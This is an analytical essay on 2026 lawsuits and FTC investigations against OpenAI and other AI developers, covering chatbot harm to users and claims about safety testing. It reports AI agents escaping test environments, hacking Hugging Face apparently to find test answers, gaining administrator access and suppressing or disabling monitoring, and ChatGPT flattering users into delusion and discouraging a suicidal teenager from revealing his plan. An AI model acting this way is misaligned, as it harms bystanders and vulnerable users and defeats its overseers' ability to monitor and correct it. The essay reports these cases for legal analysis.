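Florida stayed out because its attorney general thought the terms were too lenient. New Mexico, which had already won its trial, was also outside the deal. Split equally among 48 states, $18 billion would give each one $375 million, the same amount the jury awarded New Mexico, which has about two million people. Per resident, New Mexico's verdict is worth roughly three times as much as the settlement, which is paid over a decade. But the settling states avoided the risk of losing at trial or on appeal, and they got changes to the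 product immediately.

A leading AI company could afford a similar bill. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion. Paying $18 billion in equal installments over ten years would take 3.6% of that revenue each year. At its reported revenue, OpenAI takes in enough to cover the FTC's maximum penalty for one violation in about half a minute.

The sums at stake for OpenAI are probably smaller for now than in the Meta deal. Eight states with about 24 million residents sued OpenAI in October (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). If they settled at Meta's rate of about $57 per resident, they would receive around $1.4 billion. This estimate is rough because the harm, the evidence and the state statutes all differ. The Meta cases took nearly three years to settle after 29 states sued in 2023, and almost every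 state had joined by the end.

### A small agency that answers to the president

The FTC has seats for five commissioners, but it had only two, Andrew Ferguson and Mark Meador, from Melissa Holyoak's departure in November 2025 until at least its April 2026 budget request. Two are enough for a quorum, according to Reed Smith's *And Then There Were Two*, but either can block a case by voting no. Both are Republicans, so there is nobody from the other party to publish dissents like those in which Ferguson and Holyoak argued against the Rytr order.

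In November 2026, President Trump nominated Christopher Mufarrige, who runs the FTC's consumer protection work, to an open seat on the commission. The Senate scheduled a hearing for December 1, as the administration hurried to confirm its nominees before Democrats take control of Congress in January, according to *Trump's latest FTC commissioner pick faces senate hearing* (Godoy, 2026).

Congress gave the FTC $383.6 million and 1,100 full-time positions for fiscal year 2026, according to Epstein Becker Green's *FTC Submits Budget Request for FY 2027*. The agency has asked for $426.7 million and 1,183 positions for 2027, including 583 for consumer protection. Those employees also handle robocalls, scams, children's privacy and websites that refuse to remove intimate images. The requested budget equals just over three days of OpenAI's revenue. Ferguson told MLex (2026) that the agency needed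 the increase partly because its lawsuits are expensive. A case against a frontier developer would be especially expensive because the FTC would have to pay experts to assess the company's models and safety tests.

The president's control over the agency also affects how effective its orders are. President Trump's stated reason for firing Commissioner Slaughter was that keeping her was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities, NPR reported. *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter* (Branch, 2026) observes that the AI policy statement the FTC released soon after the Supreme Court upheld the firing closely follows the president's AI agenda. Lawyers at the firm Wiley expect enforcement to shift more from one administration to the next, according to Law360's *FTC's Changing Model Raises Questions About Its Mission*.

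Presidential control of the FTC has a democratic argument in its favor, because elected leaders are accountable for their priorities in a way that independent commissioners are not. But it weakens a remedy that depends on keeping a company under threat of penalties for many years. The FTC normally has to offer penalty cases to the Justice Department before it can bring them itself, and the president controls both. A developer that expects a friendlier administration may not take the threat seriously. Rytr's order was supposed to last 20 years, but the FTC canceled it after 53 weeks.

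## State suits over harm to chatbot users

While the FTC investigates, several states have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on its users. Florida sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. Eight more states sued on October 14, and Texas sued on October 23. The states accuse OpenAI of describing ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and of offering a chatbot whose conversations hurt people. The two accusations need different evidence, and some of the most disturbing facts in the suits do not show that OpenAI misled anyone.

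### Four statements that Florida calls false

Florida's complaint opens with a screenshot from ChatGPT.com that describes the chatbot as "built with safety in mind", according to Mealey's *Florida Files Negligence, Strict Liability Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). The state responds "Not so", then quotes other statements and alleges facts that contradict them.

| Statement | Source | What Florida alleges |
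|---|---|---|
| "built with safety in mind" | OpenAI's page for parents | OpenAI tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for one week instead of months, and Altman overruled staff who wanted more time |
| "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" | LinkedIn post | The free version had no age check, and parental controls worked only if a family chose to link its accounts |
| Safety is "core to our mission" | OpenAI's website | OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on the control of advanced AI, gave it 1% to 2%, and later dissolved it |
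| "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | Altman, describing GPT-5 | AI assistants, including ChatGPT, made errors in about 45% of answers about the news |

The claim about teenagers is the best one for Florida to challenge. It addresses parents about safety, and "by default" suggests that they need do nothing. Florida also cites researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, who posed as a 13-year-old girl and got ChatGPT to write three suicide notes. But the group published its tests in August 2025, a month before OpenAI introduced parental controls, and the LinkedIn post was still online in June 2026. Florida needs tests of the version that teenagers were using while OpenAI displayed the claim. OpenAI will also argue that "helps" does not promise complete safety, just as a seat belt helps keep passengers safe even though some still die. That defense would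 fail if the protections seldom worked.

The other statements are harder to disprove. One week of testing in 2024 is weak evidence about how OpenAI built GPT-5.5, its main model when Florida sued. The allegation about computing power concerns a specific promise, so Florida might do better to challenge that promise directly. However, few people choosing a chatbot would have read it. Altman's boast about experts closely resembles a slogan that Bilal Sayyed classed as puffery, and the 45% figure covers several companies' products.

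Florida has better evidence on health. It alleges that OpenAI's social media posts encouraged people to trust ChatGPT with their healthcare, and it cites a randomized study in which people who consulted AI chatbots got the diagnosis wrong as often as people who relied on themselves. Two participants described nearly identical symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. This evidence is more directly relevant to OpenAI's claim than errors about the news are, because it concerns the same use that OpenAI advertised.

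### Ten counts under several kinds of law

Florida brings four of its ten counts under the state's consumer protection statute. In them, it accuses OpenAI of deceptive, unfair and unconscionable practices, and of collecting children's data in violation of the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA).

Florida's unfairness count could be easier to prove than a federal unfairness claim. Florida's Supreme Court has defined an unfair practice as one that offends public policy and is immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious. The FTC dropped most of those criteria in 1980. Florida's lawyers also plead the modern injury test, so they can argue the count under either test.

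The unconscionability count looks weaker. Florida itself says the claim requires both a lack of meaningful choice and unreasonably one-sided terms. ChatGPT's users can't negotiate its terms, but they can use a competing chatbot, and Florida objects mainly to the product's lack of safety rather than to any term of the contract.

The children's data count depends on whether OpenAI had actual knowledge that it was collecting a child's information, which COPPA requires when a service is not directed at children. Florida infers this knowledge from widespread reports that children use ChatGPT. OpenAI could reply that knowing some users are children differs from knowing that a particular user is one. Conversations in which users gave their ages would be much better evidence.

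The remaining six counts come mainly from the common law:

- Negligence, gross negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation require the proof of actual injury or reliance that a consumer protection claim usually does not.
- The two product liability counts, for defective design and failure to warn, do not require carelessness, but Florida must show that ChatGPT is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida accepted that a chatbot app could be one, so far as the claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed.
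- Public nuisance requires harm to the community, such as to public health. Courts disagree about applying it to products. Oklahoma's Supreme Court, for instance, refused in 2021 to extend it to the marketing of opioids.

The worst events in Florida's complaint fit negligence, nuisance and perhaps unfairness better than they fit deception. In 2025 a student killed two people and injured six at Florida State University. Florida alleges that ChatGPT had told him when the student union was busiest and how to operate his gun. No false safety claim by OpenAI led him to attack, and his victims may never have used ChatGPT. A parent who wrongly believed that ChatGPT checked users' ages would be a better witness for the deception count.

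Florida names Altman in every count except fraud. Its strongest allegations against him are that he chose which features to release and personally cut short the testing of GPT-4o. Many pages of the complaint cover his disputes with former colleagues and his conduct at earlier companies. That history may affect whether a jury believes him, but it does not show what OpenAI told Floridians about ChatGPT.

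### A return to state court and a request to stop development

OpenAI moved the case to federal court because the complaint relied on COPPA, a federal statute. Florida replied that it was using the alleged COPPA violations only to show unfair practices under state law, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports that the federal court sent the case back in September for lack of jurisdiction. The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI broke any law, but it should encourage other states because it suggests that they can use a federal privacy standard and keep their cases in state court.

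On September 28 Florida asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The June complaint had asked for an end to misleading safety claims, for warnings about risks, and for parental consent before OpenAI collected data from children under 13, but it had not specifically requested either measure sought in the motion. The motion also relies on later incidents in which AI agents bypassed their restrictions, according to Walker and Lotz's *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the motion as undecided.

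A court normally grants a temporary injunction only if the plaintiff will probably win and preventing the harm can't wait for a trial. The evidence about teenagers supports some restriction on minors. But a complete ban would also cut off children who use ChatGPT for algebra, so the judge might prefer to require age checks and linked parental accounts. The request about development is harder to justify under a consumer protection statute. Florida would have to show that unsupervised development is itself likely to injure people, and define "guardrails" precisely enough for a judge to enforce them.

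Texas has asked for similar orders in its own suit, which also names Altman. According to Smalley (2026), in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*, the state wants a court-appointed expert to approve new models. This would establish who decides whether to approve a model, but the expert would still need a standard for how safe it must be. Smalley notes that Ken Paxton, the attorney general who brought the case, was then in a close race for the Senate. His candidacy is a reason to read his public statements skeptically, but it doesn't affect whether the allegations are true.

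### Eight suits with one theory

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on October 14. They filed separately but share counsel, and their complaints contain large identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). This arrangement reduces each state's costs and gives both the states and OpenAI eight chances to persuade a judge. A ruling under one state's statute will not bind the others.

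The states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, according to Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). They say the company abuses that trust when the chatbot reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice or helps plan attacks. On this theory, the design itself is an unlawful practice, regardless of what OpenAI said in its advertisements.

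A chatbot can become too agreeable without anyone intending it. Developers train a model partly on people's ratings of its answers. If raters prefer answers that support their own opinions, training makes such answers more common, including when the user is wrong. Researchers call this sycophancy. Memory of past conversations can strengthen it by letting the chatbot tailor its praise to what the user has revealed.

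Florida's complaint gives the example of Allan Brooks, who had not finished high school. He discussed mathematics with ChatGPT and came to believe he had made a revolutionary discovery. When he asked whether the chatbot was role-playing, it assured him it was not. It also told him he needed a paid subscription to develop the theory, and he bought one immediately. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later examined the conversations and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

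A state could argue that this is deceptive on two grounds. The first is that the chatbot's first-person, emotional language implies that it has feelings. Most adults know they are using software, so this argument is stronger for young children, whose understanding the law takes into account. The second is that what ChatGPT told Brooks about his theory was specific and false, and at least one of those statements led to a sale. OpenAI would answer that a model's errors are not the company's own claims, but that defense is weak for a business that lets its software persuade customers to upgrade.

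An unfairness claim fits the theory better than a deception claim, because the state would not have to identify a false statement. Flattery is also hard for users to guard against, because it makes them less suspicious. Brooks asked whether the discovery was real, as a careful consumer should, and the answer drew him in further.

The benefits of an agreeable chatbot are a more serious obstacle for the states. Many people want a chatbot to be friendly, and one that challenged every statement would be tiresome and sometimes cruel. A state should therefore target a narrower practice, such as rewarding agreement in training without checking how the model responds to users who are delusional or suicidal.

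Some of Florida's evidence on this point is thin. It cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no", but "yes" is the right answer to many questions. An internal test would be more useful if it showed that OpenAI had rejected a less agreeable version of ChatGPT because that version lost some users, even though it encouraged fewer delusions.

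### Testing claims and harm to teenagers

The October suits also accuse OpenAI of misleading people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Florida makes the same accusation. As evidence of haste, it alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to get ahead of Google, and that OpenAI's own preparedness team later described the testing as "squeezed".

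A rushed test is deceptive only if OpenAI had led consumers to expect a better one, so the states need a public promise about the kind of testing that OpenAI skipped. None of the four statements above mentions how long OpenAI tests a model. Florida also cites the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, which allegedly required extensive evaluation and outside auditors for high-risk systems. OpenAI could argue that GPT-4o was not high-risk, or that a policy on catastrophes gave parents no information about conversations with teenagers.

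Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from sharing it with parents, friends or the authorities. If Arizona can prove this, it will help with two parts of the unfairness test, because isolation can make a crisis worse and cuts the teenager off from the people best placed to prevent the injury.

Florida describes the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. According to a suit that Florida cites, he wrote about leaving a sign of his plan where someone might find it and stop him, and the chatbot urged him not to leave it. A company can't easily blame parents for failing to intervene if its product helped keep them from finding out.

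Other evidence about teenagers comes from different products. Florida cites a Drexel University study of dependence, which analyzed teenagers' posts about companion chatbots. It also cites a study by the psychiatrist Andrew Clark, who tested several therapy and companion bots. These studies show that the danger is plausible, but not how often ChatGPT harms the teenagers who use it.

### Companion chatbots and the FTC's study

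Companion chatbots play characters who act as a user's friend or romantic partner. The company is selling this simulated relationship, so an adult customer would struggle to claim surprise at the chatbot's affection. A state has a better case if children use the product or if the company presents a character as a therapist.

Kentucky sued the maker of Character.AI, a companion service, in January 2026. The company had announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 the following month. The state says other harmful features remained, including one called Stories, in which minors could set up scenes between characters. Ending the open-ended chats makes a court order against them less urgent, but it doesn't excuse any earlier violations. Kentucky must still show what the company told parents and what the remaining features do to children.

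Kansas first considered a 2026 bill that would have made it illegal to train a chatbot to simulate human relationships, pose as a healthcare provider or encourage suicide, but the bill did not get past a committee hearing. OpenAI might argue that the bill would have been unnecessary if existing law already covered this conduct. However, the attorney general's office had already described the bill as an addition to its broad existing powers, according to Kelley Drye's *State AGs and Consumer Protection*. The bill's failure is weak evidence that existing law does not cover the conduct, because legislatures often add penalties for conduct that is already illegal.

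In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies make money from engagement, test for harm to children, enforce age limits and inform parents. It issued the orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which allows it to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. These studies can take years, as did one on social media and video streaming that began in December 2020 and produced a report in September 2024. The FTC can't use a study to order a company to change its product, but the answers could help it decide which practices to investigate.

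In December 2025 a bipartisan group of attorneys general also wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others to demand stronger safeguards, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025). The letter cited numerous incidents of harm, particularly among vulnerable people. This warning makes it harder for those companies to plead ignorance of similar injuries that come later.

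### OpenAI's defense and the teen version

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, with stronger protections around subjects such as suicide and sexual content. In response to the October suits, the company also cited parental controls and reminders to take breaks. It told Platformer that it had "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system could be perfect. It said it wanted to work with the states on industry-wide rules. After Florida sued in June, the company acknowledged that its safety work "will not bring a child back", according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*.

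The argument for common rules is reasonable, because a teenager who loses access to ChatGPT may switch to a chatbot with fewer protections. But this policy argument is not a defense to a charge of deception. OpenAI's phrase "industry-leading" is also a new safety claim. It compares the company's protections with its competitors', so OpenAI should have tested both before making it.

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, concluded in October that some of the teen version's protections did not work as intended. It urged OpenAI to limit ChatGPT to adults until the company could offer teenagers a safe product. But a state would need to know how often the protections fail, and whether teenagers fare better with them than without, to refute a claim that they help.

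According to an Associated Press story published by Fortune, every allegation in the October suits might predate the teen version. The states replied that it was far from clear that the new version was any less dangerous. The timing matters more for an injunction than for penalties, because a judge may see little need to order more protections if the new ones work. Common Sense Media's findings are therefore most useful to the states in seeking changes to the product.

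### Reliance, causation and the version used

The required proof varies with the legal theory, even when several theories concern the same conversation.

| Theory | Must someone have relied on a safety claim? | What the state must connect |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Usually not, if the claim was likely to mislead | The claim and a reasonable consumer's choice |
| Unfairness | No | The practice and a substantial injury |
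| Fraud | Yes | The false claim, the person's belief in it and the resulting loss |
| Negligence or product liability | No | Carelessness or a defect, and the injury |
| Public nuisance | No | OpenAI's conduct and harm to the community |

Florida's fraud count has the largest gap. The state alleges that consumers relied on OpenAI's safety claims and that minors then harmed themselves, but it does not identify a Floridian who did both. Florida's definition of deception also refers to the consumer's "detriment", so OpenAI may demand some proof of loss for deception too. A parent who paid for a subscription because of the claim about teenagers would be a useful witness.

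Causation is hardest to prove for loneliness, dependence and declining mental skills. Florida cites a four-week study in which people who used ChatGPT most were lonelier and socialized less, but lonely people may use chatbots more. The state would need evidence that distinguishes between these explanations, such as an experiment that assigns people to different amounts of use.

The states must also match each injury to a version of ChatGPT. Florida says that Raine, Brooks and three other people in its complaint used GPT-4o. It then quotes OpenAI's admission on April 29, 2025 that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI was describing an update it had released the week before and was withdrawing. Raine had died earlier that month, before the update, so the admission does not show how his version behaved. Florida has to prove that from his conversations and OpenAI's internal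 tests.

The evidence of causation is weaker for the killings in Florida. The complaint does not say which model the Florida State University gunman used, or which one advised the man accused of killing two University of South Florida students in 2026. Without that information, the state can't show that the rushed testing of GPT-4o contributed to either crime. Most of the other people in the complaint lived outside Florida. Their experiences may show that OpenAI knew of a danger, but the state still has to prove violations that affected Floridians.

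The other states face a similar task. Iowa's attorney general accuses OpenAI of lying to Iowans, so the state must show that the company's statements reached them. Arizona needs records of conversations in which ChatGPT told teenagers to keep secrets from their parents. Idaho has alleged a threat of "civilizational collapse", which will be much harder to prove than an injury to an Idaho teenager. Arkansas, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia can share experts and studies with the others, but each also needs evidence about its own residents. Texas must connect OpenAI's statements to Texas consumers and show that Altman was personally responsible for those statements.

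OpenAI probably holds much of the missing evidence. Its records, if it kept them, could show when a conversation took place, which model answered, whether the account belonged to a minor and which protections were on. The states could then compare these details with the safety claims on OpenAI's website that day.

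## Suits and investigations over testing and containment claims

California is suing OpenAI over how it tested experimental models that the public could not use and over what it said about those tests. The FTC is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which have reported that agents escaped during tests. These cases take consumer protection law further from ordinary sales than the chatbot suits do, because the agents harmed organizations that were not acting as the developer's customers.

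### The July incident and the complaint that followed

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks to get an accurate result, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Agents running on the models left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it days before OpenAI realized that its agents were responsible.

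On August 3 the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen colleagues wrote to OpenAI that it may have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws. Their letter did not identify a misleading statement. They told the company to preserve records of earlier intrusions, oversight of tests and any concerns about safeguards. They also asked it to stop prompting models to attempt advanced attacks until it could show that such tests were under control. This request could make it harder to comply with the rule on substantiation, since a developer that never measures a model's hacking ability has little basis for calling the model safe. Testing on properly isolated computers would satisfy both the request and the rule.

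In the complaint filed on November 16, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI's assurances of robust monitoring and secure test environments were misleading because the company continued its experiments despite evidence that its controls were too weak. The state also describes attacks, which became known later, on databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases holding health information.

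### Three ways to break the Unfair Competition Law

California's Unfair Competition Law bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. The ban on unlawful practices lets a plaintiff treat a violation of another law as a violation of this one. McGuireWoods (2025) describes a private suit that invoked all three grounds by alleging that ChatGPT in effect practices psychotherapy without a license.

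For the attack on Hugging Face, California could most obviously borrow a computer crime law, such as the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told KQED that a foreign state that had intentionally done the same thing would probably have violated the act. But the act's main offenses require a knowing or intentional intrusion, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. California would have to persuade a court to treat the agents' aims as the company's intent, or borrow a law that punishes carelessness.

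The unfair branch does not require a violation of another law. California courts have not settled on one standard for unfairness in consumer cases. Some weigh the practice's harm against its usefulness, some look for a conflict with a policy in a specific statute, and some apply the federal injury test. If the court weighs harm against usefulness, California should not challenge hacking tests themselves, because a developer needs to know what a model can do before releasing it. The state has a better case against running those tests without reliable isolation and monitoring.

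OpenAI mainly gained speed by leaving those safeguards out. It has since said that stronger security caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The company can use that to show that the safeguards were expensive. But in August it paused some work on a new model, Astra, until it had better controls, so it could evidently accept some delay.

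To prove the fraudulent branch, the state must show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive members of the public. It does not have to show that OpenAI meant to deceive them or that anyone relied on the statements. Since a 2004 ballot measure, private plaintiffs have also had to show that they lost money or property. The four nonprofits that sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX on November 12 want to halt the development of advanced AI, and this requirement could be an obstacle if they rely on this law. The commentary *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) finds their evidence of models evading controls credible but their claims about human extinction speculative.

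California is seeking penalties, court-ordered changes and the return of money, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). At $2,500 per violation for each of the two named defendants, the maximum penalty would be $400,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation. If it instead counted each of a hypothetical one million misled Californians, the maximum would be $5 billion. The state therefore has a strong financial reason to emphasize what OpenAI said, even though the attack is more dramatic.

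### What 80 incidents would prove

According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A court would need to know what happened each time. The incidents would support a claim of robust monitoring if OpenAI's own monitors caught nearly all of them within a minute and stopped the agents, but they would contradict it if outsiders discovered half of them or if some lasted for days.

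The number of tests matters less here than for chatbot errors. If a company says its test environment can contain a model, one long escape can disprove that claim, even if the failure rate is as low as eighty in ten million tests. A more cautious statement, such as that the company works to prevent escapes, would still be true after many of them. The complaint's introduction paraphrases OpenAI's assurances, so their exact wording and dates will be important at trial.

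OpenAI needed a reasonable basis for a statement in March when it made it, but an escape in July does not show that the statement was dishonest. California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of escaped agents in the weeks before the attack. Either finding would help the state, because staff who ignored the signs had reason to know that the assurances were wrong, and if staff missed them, the monitoring did not work as described. The August letter raises a possible third problem, quoting a press report of earlier tests in which monitoring systems "had been disconnected".

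Some of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. The Associated Press article *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes two that the complaint cites. In early October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. These reports do not prove that earlier assurances were false, but they would be more damaging if OpenAI kept the old assurances on its website after learning that agents could turn the monitoring off.

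OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The company said it had published a technical report and an independent one, notified affected organizations, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing misalignment, meaning behavior that departs from a model's instructions or goals. It also said it would keep working with the attorney general's office.

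Those steps may persuade a judge to order fewer changes or a smaller penalty, but they don't show that the assurances were accurate when OpenAI made them. The argument about other labs is relevant to an unfairness claim, because a court may ask what a careful developer would have done. It is weaker against a deception claim, because a lab can mislead the public about how well it contains its models even if every other lab has the same trouble containing theirs.

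California and OpenAI also disagree about how open the company has been. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI calls its effort "extensive and transparent". Both could be partly right, since a company can publish a detailed account of an incident and still withhold the records an investigator would need to check it.

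### Customers, purchases and bystanders

OpenAI can argue that there was no consumer because nobody bought the experimental models. But millions of people and businesses bought its other products, and its assurances were about how it runs its whole business. California's law also helps the state because it covers business practices in general, and its test is whether the public was likely to be deceived. The FTC would have to show a closer connection to consumers.

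The tests might matter directly to customers. California alleges that swarms of experimental agents also attacked OpenAI's internal systems and gained administrator-level access to critical ones. A law firm that uploads contracts to ChatGPT would want to know whether an escaped agent could reach those contracts. The state's consumer case would be much stronger if the state could show that the affected systems held customers' data, even if the agents never opened it.

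It is harder to say whether the assurances affected a purchase. Someone who uses ChatGPT to plan dinners may never think about test environments, but a bank choosing a supplier of AI agents probably would, because a developer that can't control its own agents may not be able to control the ones it sells. Security questionnaires and sales presentations that repeated the assurances would be good evidence that business buyers cared about them.

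Some consumers also care how a company makes a product, apart from how well it works. In 2011 the California Supreme Court allowed a suit by people who had bought locks labeled "Made in U.S.A." that contained foreign parts. The locks worked, but the buyers said they would not have bought them without the label. A subscriber could similarly object to paying a company whose experiments endanger strangers. The state could test this with a survey that shows people the assurances and the facts, then asks whether the difference would affect their choice of chatbot.

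The deception theory is hardest to apply to Hugging Face itself. The agents did not need its staff to believe OpenAI's statements in order to get into its systems, and an honest statement would probably not have kept them out. California could argue that accurate warnings would have led other organizations to strengthen their defenses or regulators to step in sooner, which is plausible but depends on a long chain of events. The harm to Hugging Face is stronger evidence that the assurances were false than that they injured anyone.

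An unfairness claim fits that harm more closely. In the Qchex case, the Ninth Circuit counted the losses of people who had never used the site but had fraudulent checks drawn on their accounts. OpenAI's position is worse in one respect, because it was running the agents itself, while Qchex could blame its users. But the account holders were mostly ordinary consumers and Hugging Face is a technology company, so a federal enforcer would do well to look for individuals whose information or money the agents had put at risk.

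Even if California wins, Hugging Face may not recover the cost of responding to the attack. Restitution under the Unfair Competition Law returns money the defendant acquired through the unlawful practice, and OpenAI did not acquire what Hugging Face spent on repairs. Hugging Face could sue for negligence itself. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) proposes a stricter tort rule, under which someone who carries out an unusually dangerous activity, such as blasting, pays for the damage even if they were careful. The victim would then not have to argue over whether the test environment was good enough, but a court would first have to accept that testing an AI model is unusually dangerous in this sense.

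### Whether public nuisance fills the gap

California also asks the court to treat OpenAI's practices as a public nuisance. State law defines a public nuisance as something that interferes with health, property or the comfortable enjoyment of life and affects a community or a considerable number of people. The interference must be substantial and unreasonable. The state does not have to prove that there was a customer or a false statement, so the nuisance claim avoids the main problems with the consumer claims.

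False statements can still support a nuisance claim. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a judgment against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. Those companies had sold the paint decades earlier and no longer controlled it, whereas OpenAI controlled the computers on which its agents ran and so could have prevented the harm more directly. That control also distinguishes California's claim from the Florida Attorney General's nuisance claim over ChatGPT, which depends partly on what users did after their conversations.

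The parties may dispute how many people were affected. Most of the known intrusions had a particular target, and an attack on one company is ordinarily a matter for that company. California argues that any computer or network connected to the internet could be attacked next. That argument treats the danger as public, but a court may find it too broad, because much careless computing puts strangers at some risk. Evidence that the agents damaged a service used by thousands of people would be more persuasive than a general warning.

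Nuisance law is mainly useful for stopping a danger. A judge could order OpenAI to isolate its tests and monitor them continuously, in terms more specific than those that led a court to vacate the FTC's order against LabMD. A nuisance claim would not by itself produce the civil penalties that California wants, so the state has good reason to plead it alongside a claim that does.

California has another source of influence over OpenAI. Because a charity controls the company, it needed the attorney general's agreement when it restructured in 2025. The attorney general's office said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that it had secured concessions that "safety will be prioritized". A written commitment to the state might be easier to enforce than a blog post, since nobody would have to identify a misled consumer. But "prioritized" is vague,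 and the state would need a more definite term to hold OpenAI to the commitment.

### The FTC's investigations in 2023 and 2026

*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the FTC began its current investigation before the OpenAI incident. The incident therefore can't have prompted the investigation, although it has probably shaped the agency's questions. By the time the FTC confirmed the investigation on September 30, OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported that agents had escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks, as CBS News noted.

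Curi reported that the FTC, after demanding incident records and marketing materials from the two developers in October, planned to send demands to third-party AI organizations and make top executives testify. Testimony could be especially useful in a case about testing claims, because the FTC could ask who approved a statement about secure testing and whether that person had seen the incident reports.

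Capelouto and Gold named METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, among the organizations under investigation. METR is an unusual subject for a consumer protection investigation because it does not sell a chatbot, but an evaluator can hold useful evidence without having broken the law. Its records might show what a developer allowed it to test, whether it found a weakness and whether the developer described the results fairly. The Evolv case shows why fair descriptions of testing matter to the FTC, since Evolv had cited supposedly independent tests that it had helped to shape.

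Such demands could also discourage evaluation. A small nonprofit may have to spend months answering one, and developers may share less with an evaluator if they expect the government to read its notes. The FTC could reduce these effects by asking METR for records about specific public claims instead of everything it knows about a model.

The FTC sent OpenAI an earlier demand for information in 2023. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit described it as an inquiry into whether the company had put "personal reputations and data at risk." The agency requested OpenAI's advertisements, its statements about risks and its descriptions of the products to business customers. It also asked how the company assessed safety before releasing a model, whether the model made false statements about real people, and how a bug had let some users see other users' chat titles and payment information.

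The FTC's 2023 questions mostly concerned a product on sale and the people who used it or appeared in its answers. The 2026 investigation covers an earlier stage, when a model is still inside the company. In both, the agency's basic method is to compare public claims with internal records. The 2023 inquiry apparently produced no public complaint, so a long list of demands is a poor guide to whether the FTC will sue.

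### SB 53 and claims about catastrophic risk

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Large developers, with at least $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. These are risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage in one incident.

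California's SB 53 bans frontier AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models and how they manage those risks. It also bans large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The state does not have to prove that a consumer or a purchase was involved.

| | Unfair Competition Law | SB 53 |
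|---|---|---|
| Claims covered | Claims about any business practice | Claims about catastrophic risk and its management, and large developers' compliance with their frameworks |
| Who must be likely to be misled | Members of the public | No particular group |
| Honest mistakes | Can still violate the law | Exempt if the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable |
| Maximum civil penalty | $2,500 per violation for each defendant | $1 million per violation |
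| Who can sue | The attorney general, some local prosecutors, and private people who lost money or property | The attorney general |

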